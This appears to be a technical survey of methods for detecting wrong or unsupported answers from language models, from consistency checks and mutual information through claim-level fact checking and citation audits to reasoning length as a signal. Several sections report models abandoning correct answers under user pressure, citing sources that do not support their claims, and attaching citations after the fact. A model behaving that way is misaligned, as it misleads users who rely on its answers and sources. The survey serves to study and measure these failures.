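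These models are old and did poorly on Med-HALT, where they may often have been guessing. But the order of options also affects newer models, as Ding's test of GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions showed.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether existing error detectors distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and stable from unstable ones. The four detectors included a version of SelfCheckGPT and two scores based on token probabilities. For each of 16 models, they averaged each detector's scores separately for correct, incorrect, stable and unstable answers. Across the models, the averages for stable and unstable answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of four detectors and three question sets. The averages for correct and incorrect answers differed significantly in six.

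The results support the claim that the detectors track consistency more closely than correctness, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that they track consistency and not correctness. Half the tests for correctness were significant, and averaging over a whole model discards information about individual answers. All four tests on TruthfulQA failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, which fits a dataset full of errors that models repeat.

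### Feeding earlier answers back

Unstable answers are a warning sign only if the question has one right answer. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also works for questions with several right answers. The prompt states the question, adds "One answer to question Q is" followed by the model's earlier answer, and asks the question again. Further rounds add more answers. The method measures how much the earlier answers influence the next one.

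The researchers first showed the effect by repeating an answer of their own choice:

| Question | Initial probabilities | Repeated answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the UK? | London almost 1 | Paris | London still about 0.96 after 100 repetitions |
| What is the national instrument of Ireland? | Harp 0.94, uilleann pipes 0.06 | Uilleann pipes | Harp falls to nearly 0 |
| Name a city in the UK | London 0.96, Manchester 0.04 | Manchester | London stays fairly likely |

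The probabilities compare only the two answers named. The model appears to have learned the capital well, so the false suggestion has little effect on its answer. It has learned the Irish instrument less well, and it gives the answer in the prompt. For the city question, mentioning Manchester is no evidence that London is wrong.

The score rests on an assumption about independence: for someone who knows the truth, hearing one valid answer should not change the probability of giving another. If a model's second answer depends on its first, the model departs from this ideal. Mutual information measures the dependence:

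mutual information = Σ p(first, second) × log₂ [p(first, second) ÷ (p(first) × p(second))]

Here p(first, second) is the probability of a particular pair of answers, and the sum covers all pairs. These invented cases show how the score separates missing knowledge from a choice of valid answers:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Entropy of first answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
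| Who supervised Oppenheimer? | Born or Sommerfeld, equally often | Always repeats the first | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Who supervised Oppenheimer? | Born or Sommerfeld, equally often | Repeats the first 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Name a physicist who worked with Oppenheimer | Bethe or Lawrence, equally often | Bethe or Lawrence, equally often, whatever came first | 1 bit | 0 |
| Who supervised Oppenheimer? | Always Sommerfeld | Always Sommerfeld | 0 | 0 |

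Mutual information distinguishes the first case from the third, which entropy can't do. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, mutual information never exceeds the distance between the model's answers and the true distribution. A high value is therefore a warning, but a low value does not show that the answer is right, as the last row shows.

Answers are not independent if they are parts of a whole, such as successive steps of a procedure, or if one of them redefines the task. A model might also treat "one answer is Bethe" as a hint to name someone else, which would create dependence even if the model could give many valid answers.

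On Gemini 1.0 Pro, iterative prompting performed about as well as semantic entropy on trivia sets in which most questions had one right answer. To test it where it was meant to do better, the researchers mixed trivia with 842 "Name a type of..." questions, chosen because the model's answers to them varied widely. Semantic entropy rejected nearly all the questions with varied answers, while iterative prompting accepted many of them and made few mistakes. The mixture favoured iterative prompting because the model was almost always right on the added questions.

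Their calculation uses the probabilities of the answers, with ten samples per question. Someone who can't see these probabilities could count pairs of answers instead, but would need many more samples. If ten trials produce ten different first answers and ten different second answers, the mutual information estimated from the counts is the highest possible for ten trials, even if the first and second answers are independent.

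### Related questions and misleading context

A model may answer a question about a fact correctly but get many related questions about the people or events involved wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether such correct answers change more easily. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, in science, culture, social science and sport, and built a set of about eight related questions around each one.

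DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote three types of related question from the correct answer. For "Max Born", they might be:

- a prerequisite: "Was Max Born a physicist?"
- an implication: "Was Max Born in Göttingen in 1927?"
- an association: "Which of these physicists shared the 1954 Nobel Prize?"

One model checked that each question was clear and made sense by itself, and another had to answer it correctly without seeing the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the facts with a web search, and at least two of three human experts had to approve the question.

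The neighbourhood score combines accuracy on the target question with accuracy on the related ones:

neighbourhood score = share right on target × (product of shares right on m related questions)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the target right and gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.71. The score is 0 if the model gets any one of the related questions right 0% of the time.

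A model can answer a question the same way every time and still change its answer when the context changes. In a pilot test, Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts. When the researchers then showed it a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

The main tests used two types of interference. In one, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person. In the other, a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper made false claims or supplied true but irrelevant facts. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for facts in the lowest and highest 35% by neighbourhood score. Before the interference, the model had answered questions about all of these facts consistently and correctly.

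| Model | Other agents, low score | Other agents, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Asking the model to reconsider in a second turn usually reduced the drop in performance. For Qwen3-30B's low-scoring facts, the drop under pressure from other agents shrank from 28.8 to 16.0 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results and increased the drop for Qwen2.5-32B from 25.7 to 31.6 points.

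The neighbourhood score predicts which correct answers will stay correct under interference, but the study did not test whether it separates correct answers from wrong ones. High-scoring facts were also better known and easier, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. Computing the score requires an answer key for every related question and roughly 110 model calls per fact.

Someone without an answer key could still look for conflicts among the answers. For example, it is hard to reconcile a model's answers that Sommerfeld supervised Oppenheimer, that Oppenheimer took his doctorate at Göttingen, and that Sommerfeld was teaching in Munich at the time.

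### Disagreement and evidence

Objecting to a model's answer has a different effect from proposing another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative unsettled correct answers but rarely led the models to fix wrong ones. Stating the correct answer led them to fix at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with them did. Stating a plausible wrong answer also led them to abandon many correct answers.

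Tran followed 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again. Further requests corrected two, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. But models also follow false suggestions, so a change after the user names an answer is weak evidence that the model can distinguish correct answers from false ones.

Evidence had a similar effect. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12% under the main scoring rule. In the worst case, a sentence without the answer made a model abandon 70% of its correct answers. An outsider can test whether a model uses evidence or copies names by comparing its response to a relevant record with its response to an irrelevant passage that mentions another candidate.

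Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured resistance to pressure and openness to evidence separately. These are averages over four question sets:

| Model | Correct answers abandoned under pressure | Errors corrected after a reference note | Errors corrected when the user states the note's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
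| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The pressure message named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", so the first column overstates the effect of disagreement alone. The last two columns show that the same information had less effect when it appeared as the user's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise reports that models agree with an apparently reliable source more often than with a user who contradicts it.

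Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. On one fact-checking set, such training cut Llama 3.1's rate of yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting errors after seeing evidence also fell, by about 50. A model can therefore become more stable without its answers becoming better supported.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to objections. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models without offering alternatives. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of cases and the small DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Because GPT-5.2 almost always keeps its claim, its doing so is little evidence that a particular answer is well supported.

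The tone of a reply is also a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. Across all the models, 33% of replies contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim. A program that records changes should therefore compare the claims themselves. About 96% of the initial answers to factual questions were correct, so the study can't show whether models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, which they would have to do for disagreement to be a useful signal of support.

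## Checking the answer against outside sources

A falsehood that several models have learned can survive repetition, rewording and comparison between models, but a document can expose it.

Checking an answer against documents usually takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Search for sources, or open the ones that the answer cites.
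4. Judge whether the sources support the claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled.
5. Combine the judgements into a score.

SelfCheckGPT also works piece by piece, but uses no sources.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to biographies of 183 people. Human checkers found that English Wikipedia supported 42% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. The researchers scored claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

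Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human totals. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a small LLaMA model did, but the LLaMA version's totals were often closer because the claims it wrongly accepted and those it wrongly rejected cancelled out. An accurate total is therefore not enough for a user who wants to know which claim in an answer is wrong.

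The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, extended the method to other subjects by replacing Wikipedia with live Google searches, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes.

### Claims that make sense alone

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the checker may reject a true statement.

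The Claimify method uses a language model in three stages. It first removes material that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then drops sentences that remain ambiguous in context. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and adds inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

People often disagree about how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the available context. Missing context matters if adding it changes the verdict. For example, a claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount doesn't need to name the court, because a search will find the right one anyway.

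*TriQua* (2026) describes a simpler check. A language model first reads only the claim and looks for words that refer to something outside it, such as "other conferences". The claim fails if the original text explains what those words refer to, but passes if the original is equally vague.

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one for each state, but one could also extract "California exists". How finely an answer is split affects its score. If an answer has seven supported claims and three others, the supported share is 0.70. Splitting each supported claim in two raises the share to 14 ÷ 17 = 0.82, although the answer hasn't changed. Scores can therefore be compared only if the answers were split using the same method.

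### When the sources are silent

A checker can use a fixed collection of documents, a live search or the pages an answer cites. The choice may matter little for well-documented subjects. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia, its counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82.

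Many systems have only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", so they treat a missing source like a contradiction. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 43% of them. For another 23%, the relevant page usually left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Most of the rest were subjective statements or mistakes by the checkers.

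One of those mistakes concerned the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia includes this fact on its page about the newspaper, but not on its page about Arbore. A checker that opens only the obvious page will reject true claims like this one.

A source's silence is better evidence against a claim when the source would be expected to mention the claim if it were true. If a complete list of an actor's films omits a film, that is good evidence that the actor wasn't in it. A short biography that doesn't mention donations to charity is only weak evidence that the person made none.

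### Ten claims and one fatal error

Suppose a user asks who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate and gets an answer with ten claims. The table shows invented ratings, from 1 to 5, for relevance (how much a claim bears on the question) and salience (how central it is to the subject).

| Claims | Verdict | Relevance | Salience | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Franck supervised the doctorate | Contradicted | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
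| Oppenheimer moved to Göttingen in 1926; he received his doctorate in 1927 | Supported | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| He was born in New York; he was born in 1904; he studied at Harvard; he worked at Cambridge; he directed Los Alamos | Supported | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| He enjoyed his oral examination; he often dined with Franck | Not settled | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so the score is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. Leaving out the two unsettled claims would raise it to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.88. Both scores are fairly high even though the answer is wrong about the only thing the user asked.

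The weights come from a formula in *Beyond Precision* (2026), whose original purpose is to choose the facts that a good answer should include:

weight = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

With α and β both set to one half, the supported claims have a total weight of 2.25 out of 3.50, so the weighted score is 0.64. Using relevance alone lowers it to 0.50. Weighting helps only to a limited extent because the correct background still offsets much of the error, and a longer answer could dilute the error further.

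A stricter approach is to count only the claims that are essential to the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label each claim as vital, okay or less important. In the Oppenheimer example, only the claim about the supervisor is vital, and it has no support, so the share of vital claims with support is 0.

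To test the measures, they used GPT-4o to answer 6,733 questions, and then to make two altered versions of each answer. One changed the most important fact and the other removed it. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

| Measure | Original | Key fact changed | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims with support | 83% | 77% | 83% |
| Share of vital claims with support | 73% | 49% | 72% |
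| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45% | 90% | 42% |

Rejecting any answer with an unsupported vital claim would catch nine in ten of the changed answers, but would also reject 45% of the originals. Some of the rejected originals may contain real errors, so these rejections may not all be false alarms.

None of the three measures detects that the fact is missing, because they check only what an answer contains. Detecting omissions requires a list of facts that the answer should contain. When Wanner and colleagues used such a list, the share of vital facts present fell from 52% in the originals to 27% after the removal.

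SAFE also calculates recall, which is meant to account for omissions. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, K, and capped at 1. If K is 14, the example's seven supported claims give a recall of 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of this recall and the precision of 0.70, is 0.58. For a given K, recall depends only on the number of supported claims, so seven supported claims about Oppenheimer's childhood would give the same recall.

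It remains unclear who should decide which claims are important. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a claim by how often several strong models mention it in their own answers. That may work for a general biography, but the facts models often mention aren't always the ones a particular user needs. In a biography written without a specific question, almost any major fact could be vital.

### Citation recall and citation precision

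When an answer cites sources, a checker can test whether those sources support it. A statement is attributable to identified sources if it is true on the basis of those sources alone.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into an automatic test called ALCE. An entailment classifier reads the cited passages together and decides whether they entail the statement:

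citation recall = statements that their cited passages entail ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that count as relevant ÷ all citations

If the cited passages together don't entail the statement, ALCE counts none of its citations as relevant. If they do, ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant only when its passage alone doesn't entail the statement and the other cited passages together still do.

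Suppose an answer states that Max Born supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate, which Oppenheimer received in 1927, and cites a letter that names Born and a register that gives the year. Together the two sources support the whole statement, so recall is 1. Both are needed to support it, so precision is also 1.

Suppose the answer also cites a university record that gives both facts. The letter and the register are no longer necessary, and neither entails the whole statement, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant. Adding the better source lowers precision from 1 to 1/3. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows a real case of this problem and recommends checking citations against smaller claims. If the checker splits the statement in two, the letter supports one claim and the register supports the other.

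A system can also get almost perfect citation scores with a useless answer, by copying the first passage it finds and citing it. ALCE therefore measures whether the answer is fluent and correct as well.

### How often the cited sources support the answer

A citation is weak evidence that a sentence is supported until someone checks the cited source. In the FActScore study, citations were about as common in PerplexityAI's supported sentences (36%) as in its unsupported ones (38%).

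Newer systems cite more, but audits still find many citations that don't support their statements. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and drew on a set of 130 research questions. A program matched the sentences in each report with their citations and opened the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right subject and whether it supported the specific facts. These are some of the results:

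| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Checking that a link works and leads to a relevant page would miss most of these failures. Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a claim also failed if the cited page didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all.

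More searching made the models' citations less likely to be supported. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 10, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 46%. At 150 calls, it was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% at 2 calls to 58% at 150. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Models that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

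*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public systems, including research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Just over half of the 303 test questions were about debated issues, and the rest came from experts in various fields. The researchers compared every statement with every listed source, so a statement counted as unsupported only if none of the sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to.

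| System, August 2025 | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 13% | 79% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 59% | 31% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 75% | 72% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90% | 62% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 98% | 58% |

The figures for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. If sources supported only 2% of its relevant statements, most of its accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The audit's software also couldn't read about 15% of the pages, so it may have missed the only source that supported some statements. The automatic judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

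Other audits report better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another set of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These rates depend on the questions and scoring rules as well as the systems, so a rate from one audit may not hold elsewhere.

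Some cited sources don't exist. In *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers and cited a link to a page that doesn't exist. This error is easy to detect, but finding out that a real page doesn't support the claim requires reading the page.

These audits also generally treat an answer's citations as fixed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the cited sources may change when the same question is run again.

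### False sources and copied sources

A source can entail a claim and still be wrong, like the reference work that names Franck. Min and colleagues define their score relative to a source the user trusts, and they assume the source doesn't contradict itself. Even Wikipedia sometimes does. One passage stated that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards, while a table listed one.

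Several sources give better support than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a reference work is four times as likely to name Franck when he was the supervisor as when he wasn't. Starting from even odds, one work that names him raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Five independent works that name him raise the odds to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But if the other four copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1.

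Counting citations can't distinguish independent sources from copies. *DeepTRACE* measures redundancy with source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements. If five sources each support an answer's only claim, source necessity is 1/5, whether the sources are copies or independent investigations. A checker has to look for signs of copying, such as the same wording, the same unusual mistake or a reference to the same original.

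### Citations added after the answer

A model can form an answer first and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization and describes a test for it. The test copies words from the model's answer into a passage the model didn't cite, then checks whether the model now cites it.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with added controls. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

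The model switched its citation in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the rate was 0 because the researchers had chosen passages that the model didn't cite. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers had similar rates.

The result shows that a few matching words can determine a citation. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since a model could use the right passage and then cite the wrong one. The test can also miss citations the model added afterwards, if four words weren't enough to change them.

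A citation added after the answer is written can still support it well. If the university record names Born, it supports the answer even if the model guessed first and found the record later. In practice, such citations are often poor. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% when ChatGPT read the passages first. The answers were almost equally correct in both cases.

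Searching for a source that agrees with a finished answer also gives a biased picture of the evidence. Someone looking for support for "James Franck" will find the faulty reference work and may stop there. Searching with the question alone, or looking for evidence for each rival answer, is fairer.

### Fabricated statistics

A source can look careful and still contain impossible numbers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley tested whether language models take this into account when they combine sources. They ran more than a million trials on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

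In each trial, the model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave estimates, and then gave its own. The researchers varied how one of the sources, an analyst, presented a claim. The analyst could give a bare number, describe a plausible method, or add valid or impossible statistics to that description. The impossible statistics came from three fields:

- Customer retention: a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers. A realistic interval would be 3 to 4 points wide.
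- Advertising: a p-value of 0.00003 from a test that can't produce a value below 0.00029.
- Public health: a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too unreliable to correlate so strongly.

The analyst's influence on the estimate is:

source preference index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

For example, if the other sources average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, the index is (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = 0.82. A value of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

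When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the method increased the index, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Yet the models could often identify the same flaws when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone.

The results differ greatly between the fields, which the overall figure doesn't show. The next table averages the results over the six models. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. That share would be 25% if all four had equal influence.

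| Field | Flaw identified when reviewed alone | Method without statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 99% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising | 8% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 78% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The public health results best support the study's conclusion. Five of the six models usually identified the flaw when they saw the claim alone, but all six gave the impossible statistics at least as much weight as the valid ones. In advertising, the models rarely identified the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so their failure to discount it is less surprising. In customer retention, they discounted the impossible interval considerably but still gave it slightly more weight than a method with no statistics.

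Models often relied on a source even after identifying a problem with it. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%.

The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that this made the models more sceptical in general, because it often reduced trust in valid statistics too. But the gap in the index between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, so they also became somewhat better at telling the two apart. For Opus 4.5, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The checklist depended on knowing the possible flaws in advance.

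A checker that uses a language model should assess each source separately before combining them. A general criticism isn't enough to reject a source, since all six models also criticised every valid claim when asked for a statistical review. The checker should have to name a specific flaw, which a person or a simple program can verify.

### The Confidence-Evidence Ratio

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes comparing how sure a model sounds with how well the evidence supports its answer:

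Φ = expected confidence ÷ expected evidence support

A value near 1 means the answer sounds as confident as the evidence justifies. A much higher value indicates overconfidence, and a much lower one indicates too much caution. DeVilling suggests measuring confidence from hedges and other signs of uncertainty in the text, and measuring support from signals such as overlap with authoritative sources.

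In two of the earlier answers about Oppenheimer, the model stated 85% confidence in Born, the documented answer, and 99% in Sommerfeld. If we assume support of 0.9 for Born and 0.1 for Sommerfeld, the ratios of confidence to support are 0.85 ÷ 0.9 = 0.94 and 0.99 ÷ 0.1 = 9.9. The ratio identifies Sommerfeld as the overconfident answer, but only because we assumed the support values. In practice, we would have to measure support before calculating the ratio, so we would already have a support score.

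The ratio can't replace that score either. An answer with confidence and support both at 0.1 gets a ratio of 1, the same as an answer with both at 0.9. A ratio of 1 also has a clear meaning only if both quantities use the same scale, and there is no reason 70% of claims having a source should correspond to 70% confidence.

DeVilling presents the ratio as a principle for training models and doesn't test it. DeVilling acknowledges that measuring evidence support is an unsolved problem, because overlap with sources depends on which sources are available, and counting citations may reward long answers.

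## Features of the text and trained external predictors

Searching for sources and repeating a question both take time and money. A single answer provides some signals without this extra work, such as its length and the amount of reasoning before it. Someone with thousands of marked answers can also train a separate model to recognise typical features of mistakes.

### Length of the reasoning

A model may reason for longer on problems that are difficult for it, so long reasoning could be a sign of a wrong answer. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten sets of questions with six open-weight reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5. On average, reasoning length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence, with AUROCs within 0.02 or 0.03 of each other. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC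 of length ranged from 0.62 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.81 on trivia.

The two signals overlap only partly, so Devic and colleagues also added them together on a common scale:

combined score = (confidence − average confidence) ÷ its standard deviation − (length − average length) ÷ its standard deviation

Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its reasoning averages 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. An answer with 90% confidence and 4,000 tokens scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is below average despite the high confidence. For the four models with 32 billion parameters, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Computing the sum requires a batch of answers from the same model but no answer key.

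The calculation needs only a token count, so an outsider could try it on models whose reasoning is hidden but whose count is available, such as OpenAI's. The study tested it only on open models, however.

Length is weak evidence of whether any one answer is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right ones on four question sets, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. Some models also generally write more than others, so lengths from different models are not directly comparable.

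Harder questions take more steps, which could explain the whole link between length and correctness. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. They also tested whether the link came from GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which may teach models to make wrong answers long. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC of length was 0.56 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.59 after a version without that division. The link therefore does not require this side effect of GRPO, though length was a weak signal in all three cases.

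### When length works

Devic and colleagues found that length became useful only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, however, Althoubi found length about equally useful with and without reasoning, with average AUROCs of 0.87 for four reasoning set-ups and 0.88 for four without. Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC.

Althoubi attributes the difference to the format of the answer. Across models, the AUROC of length was 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended solutions can get longer as problems get harder, but Althoubi argues that length varies much less in the other study, which used mostly multiple-choice and knowledge questions.

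The results show that reasoning training isn't necessary, but they are weaker evidence that format is the cause. All of Althoubi's open-ended sets were mathematics, so subject and format changed together. Lucky guesses also lower the multiple-choice figures. And OpenThinker2 had almost the same AUROC on MedQA's multiple-choice medical questions (0.80) as on open-ended trivia (0.81).

On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of responses with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. In Althoubi's study, length's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four test sets than on MATH-500. Anyone who uses length as a signal needs to check its direction and strength on their own kind of question.

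Where length is a useful signal, an outsider may lose little by not seeing token probabilities. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that length matched or beat every score based on token confidence on 8,000 chains of reasoning from a small open model. The study used two question sets, both in mathematics.

### What the reasoning contains

Words such as "maybe" and "wait" often mark points where the model could have continued in several ways. For OpenThinker2, counting occurrences of the 50 most uncertain of these words and word pieces gave an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length. But longer texts contain more of these words. Althoubi found that a count of hedges had an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but 0.47 after subtracting the part of the count that length predicted.

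The number of hedges per 1,000 characters avoids most of this problem, but it is not dependable either. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) held length constant in two reasoning tasks and found that wrong answers had more hedges than right ones in one task, with no clear difference in the other. Varied vocabulary was associated with wrong answers in one task and right answers in the other. *SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing hedges with explicit checks, so that a doubt counts for less if the model goes on to test it.

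*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the reasoning approaches its conclusion. It divides the reasoning text into overlapping windows, embeds each one and measures how close the embedding is to each candidate answer. This signal was strongest in the next-to-last window. On GPQA Diamond, the signal was reversed in the last window, perhaps because by then the model is writing up an answer it has already chosen.

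Given several chains of reasoning, an outsider can also score a step by the share of chains that contain it. Suppose seven of ten chains falsely claim that Sommerfeld was teaching at Göttingen in 1927, and conclude that he supervised Oppenheimer. The false claim about Göttingen scores 0.7. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each step only with chains that reached a valid answer. An unusual but sound step can score well if it appears in one of them. This helps to locate a mistake, but someone must first establish which answers are valid.

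### How to build an external predictor

An external predictor learns from marked answers which features matter and in which direction. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect models' answers to many questions that have an answer key.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Train a separate model to predict the mark from the question and answer, or from features of them.
4. Test it on new questions. All answers to a question must be on the same side of the split, or the predictor can succeed by remembering the question.
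5. Test it on models whose answers were absent from the training.

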